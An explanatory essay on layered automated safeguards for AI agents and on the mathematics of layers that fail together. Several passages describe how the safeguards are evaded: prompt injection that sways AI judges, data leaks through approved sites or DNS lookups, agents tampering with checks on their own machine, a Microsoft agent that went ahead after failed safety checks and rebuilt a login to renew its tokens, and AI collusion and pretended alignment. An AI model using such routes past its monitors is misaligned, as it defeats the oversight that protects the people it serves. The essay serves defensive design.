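# Layered automated safeguards for AI systems, and whether independent trust bases stop one failure from disabling them all

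## What the layers are and how one failure can reach them all

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files and call other services. A single command can delete a database or publish a password, so companies that use agents put automated safeguards around them. Each safeguard, or layer, can stop an action or raise an alarm about it. Using several layers at once is a form of defence in depth, which engineers have long used in nuclear power stations and other dangerous facilities. The reasoning is that no single layer has to be perfect if another catches what it misses.

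Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are unrelated, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion occasions. If the techniques always fail at the same time, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add nothing. Real stacks of layers fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on whether their layers fail on different occasions and rest on different foundations. For AI agents, a narrower question is when a layer that uses no model adds protection that one more model would not.

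### A coding agent and its six layers

A company might have a coding agent that repairs software, runs commands, reaches the internet and uses cloud credentials, the keys that let a program act on the company's rented servers and databases. The agent and five of the six layers run on one virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. The sixth layer is an outside service. One administrator account can change the settings of all six. This arrangement is ordinary but not careful. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft write in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) that the first design of their cloud operations agent also kept the controlling program, the model-written code, the tools and the credentials on one machine.

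An AI judge is a general language model that reads a proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses one in its "auto mode", which became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and it can block commands that go beyond what the user asked for.

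The guard model is also a language model, trained specifically to classify prompts, outputs or actions against a safety policy. It may read more than the judge does. For *AdaGuard* (2026), the relevant evidence includes the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. The same record can pass under one policy and fail under another. Many guard models assess a run only after it ends, too late to block any of its actions. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one that checks each tool action before it executes. It cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% on two test suites.

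The anomaly detector reads logs and flags departures from a learned model of normal activity. In the example, it raises an alarm but does not block anything. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that such a model is only as complete as the data behind it, and that an adversary who knows how it was learned can evade or poison it.

The policy engine is a separate program that checks each requested action against written rules before the action runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one with 174 rules, each a text pattern. Such an engine can stop any command that matches a forbidden pattern, but it has no information about what the user wanted.

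The outbound network allowlist specifies which internet destinations the machine may contact. A proxy, a relay that all traffic must pass through, blocks everything else. The proxy can stop an upload to an unknown site, but the simple form assumed here checks only the destination. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any setup with some network access can still leak data the agent can read.

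The last layer is the external identity provider, a service that confirms who or what is making a request, usually by issuing signed tokens that expire. In the Microsoft design, a service outside the agent's environment issues a short-lived token for each tool call. The provider can stop any action that needs a token by withholding it, but it does not assess whether an action with a valid token is sensible.

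Some actions can be stopped by only a few of the six layers. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to remove an old test database and the agent issues a command that deletes the production one. The allowlist doesn't block the command, because the agent needs access to the cloud provider's address to work at all. The identity provider issues a token if the agent's role includes deleting databases. The anomaly detector may flag the deletion, but only afterwards. That leaves the judge, the guard model and the policy engine, and the policy engine helps only if somebody wrote a rule that covers the case.

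### Kinds of layer and what they rest on

The judge, the guard model and the anomaly detector are model-based layers, meaning that a trained model makes their decisions. The other three layers are deterministic. They apply fixed rules, so the same input and settings always give the same decision, even when a gap in the rules makes that decision wrong.

Each layer also has a trust base, which is everything that must work correctly and stay uncompromised for the layer to do its job, including its keys, software, data and administrators. In the example, all six trust bases contain the administrator account, and they overlap in other places too.

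| Layer | Kind | On the agent's virtual machine | Also rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | model-based | the program that calls the model | the vendor's model and online service |
| Guard model | model-based | yes | its training data and the company's policy text |
| Anomaly detector | model-based | yes | the log pipeline and records of past activity |
| Policy engine | deterministic | yes | the rule file, written from the same policy text |
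| Network allowlist | deterministic | yes | the proxy and the list of destinations |
| Identity provider | deterministic | no | its signing keys and the provider's own service |

The two kinds of layer can depend on the same things. *guardscope* (2026) describes GuardAgent, a system in which a model turns a safety request into code that checks the agent's actions. The code may well apply fixed rules, but its trust base includes the model that wrote it.

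### Four routes to joint failure

Engineers use the term common cause for one event or defect that makes several layers fail together. Layers can also fail together without a common cause, because some actions are hard to judge. Anthropic tested its judge on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and the judge let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A guard model reading the same request would face the same ambiguity, even if a different company had built it from different data. In Yang's measurements, two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed the same 1.1%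 of actions, but both missed 5.2%. The policy engine never reads the conversation, so its hard cases come from oddly worded commands rather than ambiguous consent.

A shared component is the most familiar common cause. If the log pipeline stops, the anomaly detector has nothing to read. If someone steals the administrator password, they can change all six layers. Mehta and Agarwal at Microsoft describe a small real case in which their agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check, and the agent matched the situation to a remembered one in which shutting down had been safe, then went ahead. They also found that a checking program on the agent's own machine is a weak safeguard, because the agent can inspect, alter, kill or bypass it. In the running example, this applies to the policy engine, the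 guard model and the proxy.

Layers can share things other than a machine or a password. Ghanem lists six things that two roles in a software pipeline can have in common: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, toolchain and prompts, verification method, and the standard they check against. Buying from a second vendor addresses the shared training procedure and vendor, and part of the shared model lineage. Two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent, as an established verification standard requires, and still license the same model. For mixed stacks, the standard they check against matters most. If the company's policy text omits production databases, the rule file and the guard model's instructions will omit them too, and the policy engine and the guard model will fail together even though the policy engine contains no model.

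An attacker can search for whatever the layers have in common. One method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. If the judge and the guard model both read tool results, one planted paragraph can influence both. For this reason, Anthropic removes tool results from its judge's input. It also removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to make a bad decision. Even with separate inputs, the attacker can look for an action that every layer permits, such as sending data out through an approved site. Yang measured errors on a fixed collection of actions, without an adversary who adapts, and cautions that near-independence on such a collection does not protect against an attack aimed at the cases every layer misses. An attacker needs only one such case, even if these cases are very rare in ordinary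 use.

The monitored model may be capable enough to defeat several layers one after another, without outside help and even if the layers share no component. During an early test at Microsoft, an agent's access token for the code-hosting service GitHub expired. The agent read the source code of its controlling program, reconstructed the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens for later use. The agent had no hostile intent, but the same skill at reading code would help it get around a policy engine. Dung and Mai judge that extreme or sudden gains in capability threaten four of the seven safety techniques they examined, and they are unsure about a fifth. They also list collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to undermine the monitoring of one by another, as a shared failure mode. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns training methods, so it applies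 to runtime layers only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for the judge and the guard model, which may both fall behind as the agent improves. An allowlist cannot collude, but a capable agent can look for a flaw in the software that enforces it.

Different kinds of failure need different remedies. A judge from another vendor might catch some of the first judge's mistakes, but it wouldn't protect against a failure of the virtual machine that both depend on.

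### Misses and outages

A miss occurs when a layer is running, receives a harmful action and lets it through. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that one layer lets through, and the joint miss rate is the share that every layer lets through. Both rates depend on the actions in the test as well as on the layers. Anthropic's judge missed 17% of the real oversteps above and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports miss rates of 11% on 1,053 planted dangerous commands and 7% on attacks that the testing firm Apollo Research had designed to defeat the judge, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. These figures can't be ranked because the versions differ, and no single figure is the judge's miss rate.

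One judge in Yang's study referred 47 of 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Changing whether a referral counts as a catch or a miss reversed five of the study's conclusions.

In an outage, by contrast, a layer gives no decision because it has crashed, lost its connection or been switched off. A layer that fails open lets actions through when it breaks, and one that fails closed blocks them. Claude Code contains both kinds: two deterministic layers, hooks and the sandbox, fail open unless somebody changes the settings, while the model-based layer, an AI judge, fails closed. Hooks are rule-checking programs that companies can attach to the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a hook crashes, runs out of time or has a mistyped file path, the action usually goes ahead by default unless something else stops it, though companies can choose a setting that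 blocks it. The sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach, is off until someone turns it on, and Anthropic states that if it then cannot start, commands run without it by default. When the AI judge cannot produce a decision, Anthropic explains, auto mode does not approve the action automatically.

One layer can also bypass another. In auto mode, the fixed permission rules run before the judge, so a rule that allows every Python script would let an agent run almost anything without the judge checking it. Anthropic suspends such rules while auto mode is on. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to bypass the judge.

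Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions, with unrelated errors, together miss 1%. If one fails open, the joint miss rate rises to 10% during the outage. If a common cause makes both fail open, every harmful action passes, even if earlier measurements showed little correlation between their errors.

Some failures fall between a miss and an outage, as when verdicts keep arriving but come from a different judge than the one the test was meant to measure. During Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests to one judge with a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only trace was a single field in the record of each call.

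Misses and outages need different evidence. To estimate a joint miss rate, researchers run the same labelled harmful actions past every layer and count the ones that all of them let through. They can use probability theory to interpret the result, and they have run experiments of this type on independently written programs, panels of AI monitors, and rules paired with AI judges. Such a test will rarely reveal an outage, because every layer is normally working while it runs. Evidence about outages comes from analysing designs to trace what each layer depends on, and from records of cloud failures and break-ins. Incidents from 2026 in which agents crossed the boundaries of their tests provide evidence about the capable agent, the hardest of the four routes to study in a laboratory. Engineers also deliberately switch off part of an assembled stack, meaning all the layers running together as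 deployed, and record what still gets stopped.

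## The mathematics of layers that fail together

The product rule multiplies the layers' miss rates, which gives 1% for two 10% layers. It assumes that a miss by the first layer doesn't change the chance that the second will miss too, and there is seldom good reason to believe this of AI components. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the multiplication "simplistic". They add that no feasible test can confirm that two systems fail independently, although tests can support modest confidence or reveal signs of dependence. For example, to be 95% confident that a joint miss rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmful actions without a single joint miss. No joint misses on the 560 actions in Yang's collection would show only that the rate is below about 0.5%.

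### Correlation between two layers

Write p1 and p2 for the two layers' miss rates. Whatever causes the joint misses, this identity holds:

joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + phi × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on two columns of zeros and ones that record whether each layer missed each action. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same actions. The first term in the formula is the product rule, and the second corrects it for correlation. For two layers that each miss 10% of actions, the square root is 9%, so a phi of 0.4 adds 3.6 percentage points. This raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%. Researchers have measured phi values of about this size between pairs of AI judges.

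The correction for correlation matters more as the layers improve. Two layers that each miss 1%, again with a phi of 0.4, have a joint miss rate of 0.41%, about forty times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. Cutting each layer's miss rate from 10% to 1% therefore reduces the joint rate only about elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold under independence.

Phi is hard to compare between pairs because its largest possible value depends on the miss rates. If p1 is the smaller rate, the maximum is √(p1 × (1 − p2) / (p2 × (1 − p1))). For a layer that misses 5% and one that misses 50%, phi is at most 0.23, even if the weaker layer misses every action that the stronger one misses and so adds nothing. Comparing phi alone would wrongly suggest that this pair is more independent than the two 10% layers above. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found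 such a reversal in real data from pairs of AI agents. Yang therefore also reports phi as a share of its maximum.

Without measurements of joint misses, the layers' individual miss rates are a poor guide to how often they fail together. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions might both miss anywhere between 0% and 10% of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that filling this gap with a standard statistical model of how failures cluster can give misleading results. As data accumulate, the margin for sampling error shrinks, but the error from choosing the wrong model does not. Every value in the stated confidence interval can end up overstating reliability, with no indication of the mistake. They instead propose measuring how often components succeed or fail together, then computing the worst reliability consistent with those measurements. They studied chains of agents in which every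 agent has to succeed, whereas a stack of safeguards needs only one layer to succeed, but both present the same problem of unknown joint behaviour.

With three layers, measuring the correlation between each pair is also not enough. If each layer misses 10% and phi is exactly zero between every two of them, multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.1%. The true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, because the actions missed by one pair may or may not be the same ones missed by the other pairs. Only testing all three layers together can determine the rate.

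### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

This score is the number of unrelated layers, each with miss rate g, that would let through the same share of harmful actions. For the two layers with 10% miss rates and a phi of 0.4, it is ln(0.046) / ln(0.1), or 1.34. Two unrelated layers score 2, and a pair can score above 2 if each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

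Complete overlap gives a score of 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates. A stack never misses more than its best layer does alone, so the score has a floor of ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g), which is 1.62 for the 5% and 50% pair. A score of 1.7 for that pair would look high even though the layers overlap almost completely. Yang corrects for this by reporting how far the score lies between the floor and the actual number of layers, on a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence. The 10% pair scores 0.34 on that scale, and a 5% and 50% pair with 1.7 equivalent layers scores only 0.2.

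The measure also does not reflect how well each layer works. Two unrelated layers that each miss 90% of harmful actions score a perfect 2, even though together they let 81% of those actions through.

Some researchers who study panels of AI judges use a different count, based on the effective sample size that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys. If votes carry unequal weights w, the effective number of votes is (Σw)² / Σw². For k equally weighted votes with the same correlation r between every pair, the corresponding formula is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 amount to 2.1 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation never brings the total above 2.5. Kish's measure is not interchangeable with Yang's, because it describes how much a larger panel steadies the average vote, while Yang's describes how rarely every layer misses at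 once. For two layers with miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, Kish's measure gives 1.43 and Yang's gives 1.34.

### Some actions are hard for every layer

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee analyzed programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They showed that if some inputs are harder to handle than others, that alone makes the programs fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. Knight and Leveson later found such joint failures in real programs.

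Suppose 90% of an agent's harmful actions are easy to recognise and 10% are hard. Each of two layers misses 2% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 7.8% overall. Within each group, the two layers' misses are independent, so both layers miss 0.04% of the easy actions and 36% of the hard ones. The joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 36%, or 3.6%. If the misses were independent across all actions, it would be 7.8% × 7.8%, or 0.6%. The correlation between the layers' misses (phi) is 0.42, even though neither layer influences the other.

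The reason is that a miss by the first layer is evidence that the action is a hard one. The chance that the action is hard rises from 10% before the first layer responds to 77% after a miss, and the second layer's chance of missing rises from 7.8% to 47%. Adding more layers of the same kind reduces the joint miss rate slowly, to 2.2% with a third layer and 1.3% with a fourth, because each added layer misses 60% of the hard actions that reach it. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that hard cases are an even more serious problem for AI systems in the physical world, because testers who collect more of them keep finding new ones.

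Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula in a discussion of two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack on a computer network:

joint miss rate = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

Here θA is detector A's chance of missing a particular attack, and QA is the average of that chance over all attacks; θB and QB are defined the same way for detector B. The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. When both detectors have the same strengths and weaknesses, as in the example, the covariance cannot be negative.

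Ghanem argues that pairs of AI models are likely to have a positive covariance for a further reason. A model that tends to write a certain flaw has learned to treat it as normal code, so a reviewing model with similar training will tend not to flag it. Ghanem proposes testing this mechanism by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on flaws that the first model produced by its miss rate on flaws planted from other sources. A ratio above 1 means that the two models share blind spots. For two layers facing the same actions, the equivalent ratio is the joint miss rate divided by the product of the single miss rates, which is 6 in the example.

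The covariance can also be negative. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods, so that different inputs are hard for each program. If the second layer in the example instead missed 8% of the first group and 2% of the second, its overall miss rate would be 7.4%, hardly better than the original 7.8%. But the joint miss rate would drop from 3.6% to 0.26%, less than half the 0.58% that multiplication predicts. The pair would count as 2.3 equivalent layers.

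Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of seeking such a result:

- Under separation, designers isolate two layers from each other and from common causes of failure. The best they can hope for is independence.
- Forced diversity means using different methods, in the hope that different cases will be hard for each. It can in principle do better than independence, though nobody can say in advance by how much.
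- Tailored diversity means choosing the second layer because it is strong exactly where the first is weak, which requires knowing where the first is weak.

A test that reports one average miss rate per layer does not provide that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each layer separately on each type of attack. If at least one layer performs almost uniformly within each type, the designer can multiply the two miss rates for each type and add up the results, weighted by how common each type is. Even without that condition, the joint miss rate for a type cannot exceed the better layer's miss rate for that type. In the last example, this limits the overall joint miss rate to at most 2%, well below the 7.4% of the better layer alone, whether or not the layers fail independently.

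### When a shared component opens everything

So far every layer has been running. Now let q be the share of harmful actions that arrive while a shared component has failed in a way that makes all the layers let everything through. The joint miss rate becomes

q + (1 − q) × (product of the miss rates)

if the layers' misses are unrelated the rest of the time. Three layers that each miss 5% would together miss 0.0125%. With a q of 0.5%, they miss 0.51%, about forty times as much. A fourth 5% layer that depends on the same component brings the figure down to 0.50%. Halving q brings it down to 0.26%. If the layers fail closed, the same fault lets no harmful action through and costs the company blocked work instead.

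Reliability engineers often express the same idea with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables the other components. If each layer fails 5% of the time and beta is 10%, common causes disable all the layers 0.5% of the time, and adding more layers can't bring the joint failure rate below that. The factor is convenient for identical pumps or valves but awkward for a judge and a policy engine, because 10% of one layer's failures may be a quite different number from 10% of the other's. As Yang points out, it also doesn't indicate how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

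Real stacks have several overlapping dependencies, and a single q doesn't show which of them matter. Engineers trace them with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent it. The size of the smallest minimal cut set is the minimum number of separate failures that can cause the event.

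Only the judge, the guard model and the policy engine could stop the coding agent's attempt to delete a production database. Suppose each has a 10% chance of missing the attempt for reasons that don't affect the other two. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the company's policy text omits production databases, which would make both the guard model and the policy engine miss it. Finally, suppose that for 0.5% of harmful actions, an intruder controls the administrator account or the virtual machine, either of which is enough to disable all three.

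| Minimal cut set | As built | With a second, unrelated 10% judge | With the policy engine on its own machine and account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges, the guard model and the policy engine miss for separate reasons | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Policy text has a gap, and all judges miss | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Administrator account or virtual machine compromised | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.06% |
| Total (approximate) | 0.80% | 0.53% | 0.36% |

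In the last column, an intruder with the original account or machine still has to get past the policy engine, which misses about 12% of the time, including misses caused by gaps in the policy text. Moving an existing layer therefore helps more than buying a new one. The figures are invented, and if intrusion were less likely, buying a new layer would help more. But the structure of the sets doesn't depend on the figures, and an engineer can work it out from the design before anyone has measured a miss rate.

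Some shared dependencies are less visible than a shared account. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car in which a separate safety program checks every manoeuvre against traffic rules and physics. If the driving system and the checker use the same computed picture of the road, and that picture is missing a pedestrian, the checker approves a manoeuvre that would hit the pedestrian. Similarly, two AI judges that read the same incomplete log both lack the information missing from it.

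### A complex layer beside a simple one

Two complex layers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so their miss rates cannot be multiplied. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which a different multiplication is sound. The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system contained about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim, though not with certainty, that it had no design faults.

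Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst and suppose that it fails every time A does. The system then fails only when A fails and B is imperfect, so

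chance of system failure ≤ pA × pB

The problem of difficult cases doesn't affect this multiplication. A failure by A suggests that the current demand is hard, but that difficulty has no effect on whether B contains a flaw.

The bound depends on several assumptions. Perfection has to mean that B never fails critically in use. This is a stronger claim than saying B meets its written specification, because the specification may be wrong. The tests used to estimate pA have to resemble real demands. Each channel also has to be able to bring the system to safety alone, with very little machinery coordinating the two.

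An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 illustrates the danger of such machinery. Two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A third device monitored the fuel levels independently, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the incident to a mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer, which affected both the control and warning systems.

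The bound also treats pA and pB as known, but in practice they are estimates. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and therefore doubt B too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the requirements are sound, with a pA of 0.1% and a pB of 1%, and a 10% chance that they are badly wrong, with a pA of 10% and a pB of 50%. Multiplying the average pA by the average pB gives 0.064%, while averaging the products gives 0.50%, nearly eight times as much. This is the same difficulty effect, caused by the assessor's uncertainty instead of a mixture of cases.

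Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for everything that could undermine both channels, which turns the bound into C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With a C of 1 in 100,000, a pA of 1 in 1,000 and a pB of 1 in 100, values they consider plausible for a well-designed system, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If pA and pB both fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because it cannot fall below C. They also report a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that does not require choosing a value for C. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident of the same for pB can be 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million.

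For an AI agent, the judge could be channel A and the network proxy channel B, provided that the claim is narrow enough. One such claim is that no connection reaches a destination missing from the allowlist. If the judge misses 10% of such attempts and there is a 1% chance that the proxy has a flaw, the bound is 0.1% plus C. For the broader claim that no secret leaves the machine, the proxy is known to be imperfect, because data can leave through an approved site. In that case pB is 1, and the bound is just the judge's 10%. The same applies to a policy engine whose text patterns are known to miss some harmful commands. It may still catch many others, but it gets no credit for possible perfection. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure in testing invalidates the claim of possible perfection, and that the developers must then replace the whole channel.

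A second layer also adds false alarms. If two layers each block 2% of harmless actions, independently of each other, together they block almost 4%. Littlewood and Rushby include false alarms in their estimate of total risk, since an unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive and can itself be dangerous. Unnecessary stops by an AI agent are less dangerous, but if they happen often, users may switch layers off.

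### Attackers who look for the gap

All these rates assume a fixed mixture of easy and hard actions, but an attacker chooses the mixture. In the difficulty example, an attacker who tries only hard actions gets 36% of them past the first pair of layers, ten times the average rate. The same attacker gets 1.2% past the second pair, whose layers have opposite weaknesses. That is much lower, but still more than four times the second pair's average of 0.26%. If nobody reacts to the failures, an attacker who makes a hundred different attempts against the second pair has about a 70% chance of getting at least one through.

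Critics of using probability in security argue that attacks are deliberate, so there is no randomness to model, and that anyone who can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it. Littlewood and Strigini answer the first point by separating how a failure happens from when it happens. Although the attacker knows what the attack is, the defender does not know who will attack, when, or by what route, and can express that uncertainty only as probabilities, many of which will be educated guesses. Littlewood and Strigini accept that once an attacker has found a hole, intruders may use it heavily until someone closes it. A joint miss rate measured before the hole was found does not predict how often attacks will get through during that period.

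On the second point, they reply that the answer depends on what the copies share. In their example, any one of a group of servers can keep a service running, and an attacker wants to control all of them. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the attacker has to repeat the work for each one. If the servers all run software with the same back door, controlling the rest takes almost no extra work after the first. And if one corrupted server can quietly corrupt the others, every additional server gives the attacker another way in.

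So the critics are right about correlation measured on a fixed collection of actions, as Yang acknowledges, but wrong about independence. The list of minimal cut sets remains useful because it is also a list of the attacker's options. An attacker will pick the set that is easiest to defeat, rather than the one most likely to fail by chance, and a set with a single member, such as one administrator account, is often the easiest. Separate trust bases remove these single-member sets, so the attacker has to defeat more things.

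Littlewood and Rushby's bound also holds up fairly well against an attacker. Someone who can fool the judge every time raises pA to 1, and the bound becomes pB, the chance that the simple layer has a flaw. If it has no flaw, no action that violates the narrow property it enforces will get through. A second AI judge offers no similar guarantee, since a model with a measured miss rate is known to be imperfect.

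### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Often nobody has the data to calculate any of this. Dung and Mai work without numbers and ask which conditions would undermine which safety techniques. They examine seven ways of training or designing an AI system to be safe, and seven conditions that could make such a technique fail:

- the technique costs more in money or performance than developers will pay;
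- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment;
- checking an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it;
- good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

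The table below summarises their judgements.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that undermine it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | people rate the model's answers | capabilities, pretence, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | none |
| AI feedback | another model rates the answers by written principles | the same five, plus collusion | none |
| Weak-to-strong training | a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | the same five, plus collusion | none |
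| Debate | two models argue before a human judge | capabilities, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | cost |
| Representation engineering | researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | pretence, generalisation | none |
| Scientist AI | a system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | cost | capabilities, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one | cost, generalisation | none |

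A condition that undermines every technique in a stack is a possible common cause of failure, much like a cut set with one member. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest to use with today's models, and the same five conditions threaten all three. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical entries, so on this analysis a developer who uses one gains no new protection by adding the other. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, dangerous generalisation, which threatens six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai single out this pair as a promising combination if researchers can make them work together.

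The comparison is much rougher than the formulas. Every entry counts equally, whether the condition is likely or remote, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition might still fail on different occasions. The cost condition also differs from the others because it means that developers never adopt the technique. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from pretence and collusion in their table, but describe it in the text as possibly prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory.

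Their main recommendation is that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one with the same weaknesses as the rest. The earlier difficulty example supports this. If its second layer were replaced by one that missed 15% of the easy actions and 2% of the hard ones, the new layer's overall miss rate would be 13.7%, nearly twice that of the old one, but the joint miss rate would fall from 3.6% to 0.39%.

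## What network rules and policy engines can guarantee

Network rules and policy engines are good candidates for a layer whose weaknesses differ from those of AI judges, because neither reads the conversation between the user and the agent. A planted paragraph that persuades two AI judges has no effect on a list of approved destinations. But both base their decisions on very little information, and each covers only the requests that pass through it.

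### One outbound request

Suppose the coding agent follows an instruction planted in a web page and tries to upload a file of cloud credentials to an unfamiliar site. The company's default-deny allowlist lets the machine contact only the destinations on it.

The upload program first has to open a connection. A program can ignore a setting that directs its traffic to the proxy, so something beneath the program has to force the traffic there. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks a tool from connecting or sending to any network address except the checkpoint's. In the second, the tool runs in an isolated network whose only route leads to the checkpoint. Both rely on the kernel of the machine that runs the tool, so an agent that gains full control of that kernel can remove the restriction.

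The program also needs the site's numeric address, which it normally looks up in the internet's domain name system (DNS). This lookup can happen before the proxy sees anything, and it can leak data by itself. If the agent looks up a name that begins with a stolen password and ends in a domain the attacker owns, the DNS server may pass the whole name to the attacker. It is safer for the proxy to check the name before looking it up. According to Microsoft's *Control egress*, a guide to its Azure sandboxes, the strictest mode blocks everything except web traffic and Azure's own DNS. Whether Azure's DNS can leak data depends on which names it will look up.

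Next, the proxy compares the requested host name with the list and blocks the upload because the unfamiliar site is not on it. Agent Assembly's *Tool Execution Sandbox* documents an open-source project whose proxy refuses an unlisted host before opening any connection to it and records the attempt.

If the site were on the list, the company might still want to restrict what the agent does there. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that passes it along unopened can read the host name but not the URL path, request type or content. To check those, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the agent's machine must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the site's. Microsoft's sandboxes require this inspection for rules about paths and request types, and also for default deny. A company could use path and request-type rules to let the agent download packages from a software registry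 but not publish any.

The guarantee is strong but narrow. No request that takes this path reaches an unlisted destination, but there may be other paths. Microsoft's cloud operations agent makes outbound calls from both the sandbox where its commands run and the main program that runs its built-in tools. Microsoft's *Network requirements* warns that routing traffic through the customer's network covers only the sandbox. *Stop Means Stop* also lists effects that need no network connection from the tool: local messages, shared memory, and files that another program acts on. For example, the agent could save the credentials in a folder that a backup program later uploads.

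### One tool call

A policy engine can check which tool an agent is calling and with what arguments, whereas a proxy checks the destination. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a service for running agents in which a gateway sits between the agent and the remote tools it calls. Once a company attaches a policy to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule allows. Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions.

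*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) follows an agent's request to send an email to an outside address. A monitor intercepts the request before the email tool runs and collects the action, the event that triggered it, the user's authenticated identity and what the agent has done so far. The policy engine applies its rules to these facts, and a single denial overrides any permission. The email in this example carries two labels that together trigger a denial, so the monitor blocks it and sends the agent an explanation. For an approved web request, the monitor can add the password or key itself, so the agent doesn't need to hold it.

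All of this has to run where the agent cannot reach it, as Mehta and Agarwal found at Microsoft.

### Three conditions for a reliable monitor

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a protected resource. He required that the system always invoke the monitor, that the programs it governs be unable to tamper with it, and that the monitor be small and simple enough for people to verify.

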